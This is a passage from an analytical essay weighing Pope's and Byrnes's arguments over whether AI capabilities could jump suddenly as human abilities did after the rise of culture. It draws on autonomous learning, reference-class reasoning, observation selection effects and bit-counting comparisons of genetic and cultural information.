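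Language models complicate this argument because gradient descent, not a programmer, produced whatever lets GPT-3 work something out in its early layers and use it in later ones. Byrnes conceded that this is a kind of learning but doubted that it was enough for AGI. When a person works on a hard problem for ten minutes, the first five minutes change their brain in ways they rely on in the last five, whereas GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers.

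This argument doesn't imply a jump, and its point about culture even supports Pope. Byrnes noted that early humans had no incentive to share ideas if nobody was listening, and none to listen if nobody was sharing. AI programmers don't have this problem, because they start with a culture full of ideas.

### What transmission leaves out

Byrnes's case for a jump begins with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved the longer it ran. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he traces open-ended progress of this kind to three ingredients:

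1. **Generation:** producing new ideas and passing them on.
2. **Selection:** keeping the ideas that work or make sense.
3. **Accumulation:** building further ideas on the ones that survived, with no fixed end.

Evolution and science both involve transmission, selection and accumulation, of mutations in one case and ideas in the other. Byrnes thinks Pope explains at length how humans came to transmit so much, then reasons that AI has no similar jump ahead because it already transmits ideas well, which leaves out selection and accumulation. An AI that only absorbs and passes on ideas can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, if people weed out its mistakes. An AI with all three ingredients could go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond the knowledge of ancient Egypt.

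The criticism is only partly fair. Accumulation is central to Pope's argument, since he calculates the share of learning that lasts from one generation to the next. But he counts all surviving learning alike. If one part in 10,000 survived at random, people would inherit mostly trivia and mistakes, so some process must have selected the better ideas.

The models of January 2025 could often judge whether an idea was plausible, and the new reasoning models sometimes noticed their own errors partway through an answer. Byrnes didn't deny this, but he thought their judgements failed to accumulate. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a healthy scientific field removes it from the textbooks. A model could keep a correction only while it remained in the context window, unless developers trained the model on it. Byrnes allowed that OpenAI's unreleased models might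 already be overcoming this limitation.

### Judging ideas with and without new evidence

Selection can use new evidence from outside, as when an engineer tests a bridge or a company goes bankrupt. It can also use what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Natural selection involves no understanding, so it relies entirely on outside evidence.

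Mathematics is Byrnes's main example of discernment. Developers now use proof assistants, programs that can check every step of a formal proof, to train AI systems on problems whose answers the programs can verify. But people built most of mathematics without them. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt large parts of the subject in the twentieth century, described feeling clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. Byrnes takes him as a case of outstanding discernment without exceptional quickness. Byrnes also thinks discernment improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

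This matters because business, law and military strategy have no proof assistant. AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but this is only weak evidence of good judgement in such fields.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for discernment, because even before proof assistants existed, mathematicians could read one another's proofs line by line and look for counterexamples. Byrnes considers the objection that fields without such checks, such as moral philosophy, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thinks the objection has some truth but is much too strong, and adds that most intellectual progress uses both outside evidence and discernment. One reader offered religion as a harder example, since the best predictor of people's religion is the religion they were born into.

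Pope expects AI to need new experiments before it can extend its abilities to new areas. Byrnes denies that this makes the number of experiments a measure of an AI's progress. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of laboratory work, because they know which measurements to make and what to conclude from them. Often they don't need a new measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, Byrnes regularly finds what he needs in published papers that other people have analysed poorly.

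Byrnes is surely right that experiments are a bad measure of understanding, but they can still limit the speed of progress. A reader of Pope's essay gave an example in which testing an idea takes three weeks. A person takes a week to think of an experiment with a 50% chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to think of one with a 75% chance. With the test included, the person averages 0.50 successes every 28 days and the AI 0.75 about every 21, so the AI is only twice as productive. Byrnes replied that the example leaves out learning, because a person who spends a week on a problem is permanently better at such problems afterwards.

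### Pope's answer: a better judge than generator

Byrnes had put an early version of his argument to Pope in a 2023 comment on the essay. He suggested that a fast takeoff might begin when somebody got autonomous learning to work reliably in language models. Pope replied that this requires a gap between generating and judging, meaning that a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, keep the best and train on them. Chess has such a gap because the rules settle who won, and mathematics has one because checking a proof is easier than finding it.

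In an invented example, 10% of a model's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but convincing, and 85% are plainly wrong. A judge accepts every correct answer, every convincing wrong answer, and a fifth of the plainly wrong ones. Developers train the model to imitate the accepted answers, then repeat the process.

| Round of training | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
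| Start | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| 2 | 54% | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The model improves quickly and then stops, because the judge can't detect the errors that remain. Pope expects something like this in most fields. He observed that the world would look extremely different if people could easily and reliably tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better.

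Byrnes thinks Pope underrates human discernment, because the judge can improve too. In the example, a judge who learned to reject even half of the convincing errors would remove the ceiling, and further rounds would raise the share of correct answers towards 100%. Pope also accepted that a model's judgement might improve as it got better at generating, so they disagree mainly about how far judgement can improve in a field where there is little to check it against. If it can improve a long way, a modest advance in judgement might lead to a long run of progress.

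Another commenter accepted that autonomous learning was possible but saw no reason for it to arrive suddenly. Developers had not worked hard on it because ordinary text was plentiful and cheaper to learn from. If text ran short, they could turn to autonomous learning, which might be much less efficient at first, and improve it gradually. The commenter agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI went straight from its existing methods to learning as efficiently as people. At one token (a piece of a word) per second, 10 trillion tokens of text would give such a system about 317,000 years of experience. But the commenter didn't expect such a large change to happen all at once.

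### Ev's second visit

Byrnes replaces evolution with a story that he thinks fits AI better. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning algorithm and its basic drives. She tests some humans in Africa, leaves them alone and comes back in 2025. Ev represents AI programmers, a human lifetime represents a training run, and the 100,000 years represent a period in which AIs work things out without close supervision.

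Ev has designed many other species and always checks on them after 5,000 generations. She has never seen anything like the change in humans, who were making stone tools when she left and now have nuclear weapons. In the story, the brain's design has not changed. Humans caused this change themselves by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them.

Byrnes also uses the story to answer the idea that humans merely went through a one-time transition, from having no science to having some. He is confident that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more astonished when she returned. This is a good reason to think the gains from culture didn't end when culture began. But Pope can agree, because he claims only that the rate of progress jumped once, when learning began to accumulate, not that progress then stopped.

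Pope and Byrnes mainly disagree about whether AI has already been through the same transition. Pope thinks it has, because developers train large models and save what those models learn. Byrnes thinks it had not even started in January 2025. In his view, language models had improved a great deal in six months only because people gave them more layers, new data and better training methods, and nobody did anything comparable for humans.

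One reader expected progress to stay gradual and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, doubling accuracy takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much computing power. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is a separate kind of improvement that doesn't depend on larger models. He also distinguished it from AIs designing better AIs, which would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

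Byrnes thought a single training run with a better learning algorithm might bring about the transition, but he considered it more likely to be "more gradual than literally a single run" and to take perhaps a couple of years.

### *Foom & Doom* and the missing algorithm

Later in 2025, Byrnes made a bolder forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects language models never to reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or add to them. He thinks researchers will instead discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that works more like the human brain. He guesses that training such a system to human level will take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest language models of 2022, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough.

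Byrnes notes that the brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design, unmodified, invented both farming and computers. He uses the brain as proof that a compact and powerful learning algorithm exists, and this argument doesn't require AI training to resemble natural selection. But it doesn't show how quickly researchers would get from a poor version of the algorithm to a good one.

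Once a brain-like AI system looks at all impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow within two years, after no more than about 30 person-years of further research. He doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. He argues that language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, so most of the hard work would be done by the time it could do anything impressive. He adds that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

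A long reply under the essay argued that the first working versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as the finished algorithm, and that reducing this would take time. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a huge data centre would have a cruder version doing much of the work of AI research. Developers could also make the new approach useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. Christiano made the same point about slightly worse versions of a technology, and Byrnes doesn't fully answer it.

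Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero brings to mind the example of Go, which can support either side because a single training run can progress at a very different speed from the field. According to the same reply, one version of AlphaGo Zero, another self-taught DeepMind program, improved between hours 15 and 40 of its training from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But the field as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

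In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says the belief that language models have improved through a long series of better algorithms is somewhat misleading. To the extent that they did improve this way, he attributes it to their dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share. If he is right, slow improvement in language models is no reason to expect slow improvement in brain-like AI.

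### What would count as evidence

Byrnes told one reader that evidence from the language models of the time could not settle the argument, because he thought the transition had not yet happened. He would be impressed by AIs that kept extending their own knowledge without people supplying new data or training methods. One of his tests is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If language models did this, his prediction about their limits would be wrong, but his broader claim that autonomous learning brings rapid progress could still be true, so the broader claim is much harder to refute.

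Pope wants to base forecasts on evidence from AI development, such as how much learning developers discard and how predictably models improve with scale. In an exchange about whether one developer's training run could far surpass all earlier ones, he argued that a developer was unlikely to suddenly gain an advantage of five to nine orders of magnitude in computing power. Byrnes objected that a better algorithm could produce the same result without that extra computing power. Pope answered that his essay was about the mechanism behind the human jump, and that jumps from other sources were more likely than a jump from that one. His argument about evolution could therefore hold even if AI does jump in the way Byrnes describes.

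## What a single historical case can show

Pope and Byrnes agree that AI capabilities might jump for reasons unrelated to evolution. This doesn't settle how much weight a forecast should give the human jump. Under Pope's rule, it should get none if we understand why the human jump happened and the cause is absent from AI development. He believes both conditions hold.

### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope defends this rule with a story about engineers trying to build reliable cars. None of their prototypes has ever caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful models will burst into flames, and cites an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran the company and fitted the cars with armed landmines in place of hubcaps.

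The engineers can learn almost nothing from this. Any fuel tank can ignite in a crash, so their own cars might still catch fire, but Pope thinks EVO-Inc.'s records would mislead them even about crashes. They might decide that flying fragments were a major danger and put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not protect the fuel tank.

The story works because landmines fully explain the explosions, and anyone can check a car for landmines. Both points are less clear in the human case. Kulveit doubts that anyone understands how culture transformed humans, and people disagree about how much learning AI systems lose. If Pope is wrong about the mechanism, the human jump might have had a general cause that also operates in AI. If he is right but AI shares the mechanism, the human jump is a close precedent.

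### Mowshowitz's reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. For example, a builder might estimate the price of a kitchen from the last ten he built. The causes behind the past cases never exactly match those behind the new one, and forecasters often know something about how they differ.

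One reader defended Pope by pointing out that a useful comparison needs a relevant link. Natural selection usually favours individuals over groups, for reasons biologists understand, but this isn't evidence that elections can't favour political parties, because voting rules have groups built into them. Pope added that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and the state of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

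Mowshowitz accepted this but thought that evolution and AI development had far more in common than dust and warheads do. He also argued that if a leading car maker used landmines, as in the hubcap story, people would have a reason to trust corporations less. That lesson would be sound if people had run EVO-Inc., but Pope put clowns in charge, presumably to rule it out.

In his better argument, Mowshowitz imagines a world without a human jump, where civilisation developed over millions of years through slow, steady gains and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He thinks it would be crazy for this not to change anyone's expectations about AI. If the absence of a human jump would have made an AI jump seem less likely, then the human jump we actually see must make one seem more likely.

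Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible. It would contradict almost everything he believes about how optimising processes gain capabilities, so he would need new theories before he could say what it implied about AI. Mowshowitz conceded that if the human jump was sufficiently inevitable, people should discuss the causes that made it inevitable instead of citing the jump. He added that most people didn't find those causes obvious until they saw the result.

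### A worked example

Pope restated his disagreement with Soares in terms of probabilities. The hypothesis is that something general about optimisation tends to produce sudden gains in many settings, including AI. As Pope describes it, Soares treats the human jump as nearly certain if the hypothesis is true and nearly impossible if it is false. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way.

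Suppose a forecaster starts by giving the hypothesis a 30% chance. She thinks that a human jump had a probability of 0.9 if general factors exist and 0.3 if they don't. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that they exist, given that humans did jump:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

The table shows how much depends on the two probabilities.

| Chance of a human jump with general factors | Chance without them | Chance of general factors after seeing the jump |
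|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | About 56% |
| Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | About 30% |

Now suppose the forecaster reads Pope's essay and, having weighed everything she knows about humans, gives his mechanism a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, the human jump was nearly certain and tells her nothing, so she stays at 30%. If it is wrong, she goes to 56%. Her overall estimate is the weighted average:

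0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 56% ≈ 40%

(If 60% was her estimate before she considered the human jump, the result is about 36%, because the jump is then also evidence for Pope's mechanism.) Pope's argument removes more than half of the increase, but it would remove all of it only if she were certain the argument was right.

The same calculation applies to Mowshowitz's imaginary world. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the absence of a human jump would have lowered the forecaster's estimate from 30% to about 6%. So he is right that the human jump is evidence, but his argument doesn't show how strong it is. If the jump had a 99.99% chance with general factors and a 99.9% chance without them, its absence would lower her estimate to about 4%, but its presence would raise it only to 30.02%.

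The dispute therefore depends on whether the human jump was almost inevitable without general factors. Pope's figures don't show this, because they measure the size of the gain from culture, not its speed. He also gives no strong reason why the gain had to come quickly, and events often seem inevitable in hindsight. A probability of 0.3 may be too low for someone who finds Pope's account plausible, but one close to 1 seems too high.

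### Which causes the two cases share

These numbers come from treating the "general factors" as a single thing. Pope would prefer two causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what), one for human evolution and one for AI development. A forecaster can use human history to revise the evolution graph, then apply to AI only what she has learned about causes that appear in both graphs.

One shared cause is that a stronger optimiser, running for longer, makes more progress. In AI, this predicts that larger training runs will produce better models, which developers already expect. In human evolution, the same principle predicts an enormous jump, because culture suddenly made use of roughly a billion times more optimisation, by Pope's estimate. A forecaster can therefore learn this principle from human history and still expect AI to improve smoothly.

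Mowshowitz compared AIs that contribute to AI research to people who work out how to train other people, and AIs that seek out new training data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. Pope thought these parallels were weaker than Mowshowitz did, and he denied that the risk should be estimated by degrees of similarity.

Pope thinks that brains, unlike evolution, can teach us something about AI. His example is that people need far less data than GPT-4 did, so much more efficient designs must be possible. This example is awkward for him because a large gap between existing and possible designs might allow the kind of jump Byrnes expects.

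Yudkowsky had demanded similar attention to causes in 2013, when he argued against Robin Hanson's use of reference classes. Hanson counted perhaps four occasions on which growth had sped up with little warning: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He predicted from these that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

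Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a good guide to similar new ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping, but a poor guide to a very different causal system. He thought it a bad sign that everyone chose a different "obvious" reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of computer chips, while an online commenter used beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to look for causes deep enough to stay the same as minds improve. By this standard, the sudden jump in human capability is weak evidence about AI on its own, so his case has to rest on evidence from hominid history about the returns to better brains.

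Hanson's list suggests that the human jump may not be the only case. Similarly, a reader of Pope's essay found its explanation of how humans first outstripped other hominids plausible, but asked why farming societies later outstripped other human groups. Several accelerations with different causes would be better evidence of a general tendency than one. But farming and industry are not independent cases, because both arose in a species that already had cumulative culture, and industry built on farming.

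### What any observer would find

A further problem with learning from human evolution is that nobody can observe a history that failed to produce observers. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should soon manage to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution managed it. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every species that investigates its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is called an observation selection effect.

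Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people would be if it landed tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails.

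Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour possibilities that contain more people. Before seeing her room number, she should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads. After seeing the low number, she should return to even odds.

Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but under self-indication it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since there would then be many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data.

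Animals outside the human line of descent provide better evidence, because we could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved impressive intelligence in separate lineages, so reaching their level probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But no other surviving lineage has reached human intelligence. Slides by Shulman include the possibility that the hard step was the last one, from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow to that of a human. That would undermine Yudkowsky's claim that human intelligence was merely the "icing", since evolution might have needed a great deal of luck to produce it.

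Observer selection has less effect on claims about suddenness. A species whose abilities had grown gradually over a hundred million years could also ask about its origins, so observers need not find a jump in their past. They must find a large gain, though, because anyone who asks whether AI capability will jump belongs to a civilisation with computers and descends from ancestors who had nothing of the kind. The probabilities in the worked example should therefore describe how likely the gain was to come quickly, given that it came at all. This helps Pope, who only has to show that culture was likely to transform apes quickly, not that they were bound to develop it.

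Selection effects can also make difficult steps look quicker than they normally are. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Hanson in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all take about the same time, 0.2 or 0.3 hours, even if one of them would take a million years on average.

This effect is far too weak to explain the speed of human evolution. In a model by the physicist Brandon Carter, the gaps between evolution's hard steps should be about as long as the habitable time left after the last one, which for Earth is roughly a billion years. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If there are seven such steps and four-fifths of Earth's habitable period has passed, only 21% (0.8⁷) of planets that produce intelligent life would do so this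 early.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If the arrival of human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that another occurred in the preceding 6 million years is less than 1%. The human lineage is therefore very unlikely to have gone through a long series of improbable improvements in that time. There may have been one rare change, or only ordinary changes that natural selection could make fairly quickly. Neither possibility determines how much any one change added to human abilities.

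*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) criticises Carter's model for assuming that life evolves independently of changes in the sun, and for neglecting environmental conditions that might have delayed humans. If humans could not evolve until conditions were suitable, their late arrival is not a sign of improbable steps, and something like humans may have been fairly predictable.

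A selection effect may also exaggerate the gap between humans and other living animals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, and they attribute the extinction of all other hominids to humans. A species that eliminates its closest rivals will be far more capable than any remaining animal, even if its own abilities rose gradually. Fossils and old tools are therefore better evidence of how suddenly human abilities rose than a comparison between people and chimpanzees.

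## How much information genes, brains and culture carry

Pope counted updates to estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. But an update to a species' gene frequencies may carry much more or much less information than a small update to one brain, so it is fairer to compare bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so twenty bits can pick out one item from about a million (2²⁰).

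### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 800 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Storing only one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) assume five bits per synapse and estimate the brain's capacity at about 50 terabytes.

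These are upper limits, because a disk can be full of random digits and hold nothing useful. A common way to estimate the useful part of a genome is to count the positions where a change usually does harm. Peck and Waxman estimate in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) that these positions make up at least 7% of the human genome, which would be at least 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

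They also explain why this method is unreliable. In one model, where the effect of each position depends on every other position, a random genome of 5 million positions stops improving after only about 17 beneficial changes. Any further single change would do harm, so the method would count 10 million bits as coming from natural selection, although almost the whole sequence is still random. Positions in real genomes probably depend on each other less than this, but they do interact.

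Yudkowsky once argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that harmful mutations arise too often for natural selection to maintain more than 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA. An addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population failed to match his result, so the figure deserves little weight.

### Building a brain from a small genome

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used "genomic bottleneck" to describe the mismatch between a small genome and a complicated brain. His meaning is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's "narrow bottleneck" but differs from the loss of learning that concerns Pope.

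The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold some 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so it must supply general rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. *Lost in translation* argues that much of the brain's functional architecture therefore can't be the same in everybody. But spiders build webs and monkeys fear snakes soon after birth, so a genome can evidently supply some specific abilities.

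In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability a small set of rules could give an artificial neural network. They gave each artificial neuron a label made of ones and zeros. A small network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. Repeating this for every pair could generate all the weights of a much larger network.

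The researchers trained the two networks in alternation:

1. They trained the large network briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a new large network, which became the starting point for the next round.

They repeated this cycle 500 times for the digits. The table shows how well the final generated networks performed before any training of their own. Random guessing would score 10% on either task.

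| Task | Weights and other adjustable numbers in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a generated network played almost as well as a trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression. The photograph network started further along the usual learning curve, but it didn't learn any faster from there. The rules also didn't always help with new tasks. Those from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers, but those from the handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

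These results show that counting connections can badly overstate how much information a network contains. Fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to reproduce most of the performance of a network defined by 636,010, and the 50-terabyte estimate for the brain may be just as misleading. The results don't show that the same method could build a human brain, because Shuvaev and colleagues put the gap between genome and cortex at five or six orders of magnitude, far more than any compression they achieved.

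The experiment also leaves out the loss that Pope's argument is about, because in the second step what the large network has learned goes straight into the "genome". Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life, and acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic.

### How fast selection adds information

Natural selection adds information to a species by determining which animals breed. If a couple has sixteen young and two survive to replace them, picking one in eight conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8), even if survival depends entirely on genes. Luck usually plays a large part in survival, so selection conveys less.

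In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. For example, if a gene variant spreads from one animal in 1,024 to the whole population, the species gains ten bits. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had shown that such a replacement requires the same number of deaths whether selection is weak or strong, and Kimura recognised that this quantity equals the information gained.

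Kimura's rate depends on how much fitness a population gives up while better variants replace worse ones. He used a value of 0.199, which implies:

0.199 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation

The ten-bit replacement would then take about 35 generations. Kimura estimated that higher animals had gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995. It restricts how fast the genetic information expressed in one trait, such as intelligence, can increase, and depends on how strongly selection acts on that trait. His calculation, which allowed for sexual reproduction and temporarily separated groups, typically gave a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation.

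The physicist David MacKay then argued that sex makes evolution much faster. In his model, an animal's fitness is the number of its genes that are in their good form. Suppose there are 10,000 genes and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The number of good genes will vary between animals with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. If only the better half of the animals breed, their offspring will average about 40 more good genes than the previous generation. Sex reshuffles the genes, so the offspring also vary and selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. MacKay concluded that a sexual population can gain up to the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome, while the limit with mutation alone is about one bit.

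Worden replied that no real organism has genes whose effects simply add up. This objection is serious, but it doesn't restore the one-bit limit. The benefit of one gene often depends on which others an animal has, so reshuffling can break up combinations that worked.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They compared the possible outcomes of evolution with and without selection. The more selection changes the probabilities of those outcomes, the more information it has added. They found that:

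information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if animals reproduce alone. *C* measures how much fitness varies. It is 1 bit if only half the population breeds and every breeder has the same expected number of young.

This limit is higher than Kimura's by a factor of about the population size, because a given amount of selection adds the most information when it acts weakly on many genes. In one simulation of 1,000 genes, selection biased each gene only slightly, so each carried less than 0.09 bits, but together they carried 88 bits. Kimura and Worden got much lower limits because they treated evolution as deterministic.

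For humans, Hledík and colleagues tried an effective population of 10,000, with *k* at 2 and *C* at 0.03. This gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

The same formula casts doubt on MacKay's rate for humans, which is about 56,000 bits per generation (the square root of 3.1 billion). Even if only half of this population bred each generation, the limit would be 2 × 10,000 × 1, or 20,000 bits. MacKay's rate would require a larger population as well as genes that don't interact.

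### How fast people learn

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how fast people process information in a wide range of tasks. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first have to memorise its arrangement. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five bits a second.

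A few activities gave higher figures, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, but Zheng and Meister give ten as the typical order of magnitude. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only what affects the outcome of the task, so for typing it leaves out how hard someone presses a key, which doesn't change the text.

The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain might be learning far more than we notice. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines at a range of orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains had learned this range perfectly, they would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. That is a fair estimate of what the kittens learned about stripes, but it doesn't rule out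 much more unnoticed learning about faces, voices or movements.

Ten bits a second is also a poor measure of lasting memory, since people soon forget most of what they type or read. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used the results of memory tests, adjusted for guessing and forgetting, to estimate that people store about two bits a second and have roughly a billion bits in long-term memory by middle age. Two bits a second is the better figure for Pope's purposes. It also happens to match his two brain updates a second, as if each update stored one bit.

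### The ratio in bits

At ten bits a second, a person who is awake for sixteen hours a day handles about 4.2 billion bits in 20 years:

10 × 60 × 60 × 16 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 4.2 billion

If one part in 10,000 survives, as Pope supposes, culture gains about 420,000 bits per generation. At Landauer's rate it gains about 84,000. The table shows these two figures divided by different estimates of how fast selection adds information.

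| Rate of selection | Bits per generation | Culture's advantage at 10 bits a second | Culture's advantage at 2 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | About 1.5 million | About 290,000 |
| Round figure | 1 | About 420,000 | About 84,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | About 700 | About 140 |
| MacKay, for the whole genome | About 56,000 | About 8 | About 1.5 |

A comparison with chimpanzees suggests that MacKay's rate, which could make Pope's enormous ratio almost disappear, is unrealistic. At 56,000 bits per generation, selection could specify the entire human genome in about 110,000 generations, less than half the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet the two genomes are still very similar, differing by about 35 million single-letter substitutions, roughly half of which arose in the human line. At two bits each, spread over 250,000 generations,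 the human substitutions come to about 140 bits per generation. Many geneticists think most of them spread by chance, which would make selection's share much smaller. This count misses slight shifts in the frequencies of many genes, which could add some bits per generation, but probably not tens of thousands.

The low figures are therefore better supported as estimates of what happened in human evolution, although one bit per generation isn't a law of nature. A realistic rate might be from about one bit to a hundred or so per generation, which would make culture 800 to 420,000 times faster. Pope's figure of 100,000 falls within this range, but it could be too high by a factor of a hundred.

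The low rates also give Yudkowsky and Soares some support. At one bit per generation, selection would have added 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, to the human line since the split from chimpanzees. That small change would have had to include whatever made human brains capable of culture.

The weakest number in Pope's calculation is now the share of learning that survives. At one part in 10,000, each person would add 420,000 bits, or about 84,000 words of English, the length of a novel. It seems doubtful that a typical hunter-gatherer added this much lasting knowledge that nobody else had. If each person added only a 300-word page, that would be about 1,500 bits. Culture would then be about 1,500 times faster than selection if selection adds one bit per generation, but only about 11 times faster if it adds 140.

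However, these ratios, like Pope's, are based on only one person's learning. If a thousand people each contributed a different page, culture would gain 1.5 million bits, more than Pope's calculation requires. In practice, many of the pages would repeat one another or be lost when a small group died out.

Bits also differ in value. A child could memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which takes about 226 bits, and be no better at finding food. A useful genetic change has helped its carriers to survive or breed. Zheng and Meister also note that modifying one gene can alter the same kind of circuit at thousands of places in the brain. Counting bits therefore can't confirm Pope's assumption that a brain update is worth at least as much as a genetic one.

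The brain's main advantage over the genome is speed. Even someone who took in ten bits per second, day and night, for a century would collect less than four gigabytes, only about five times what a genome can hold. But that would take one lifetime, whereas the genome took hundreds of millions of years to reach its present form.

### Counting computation instead

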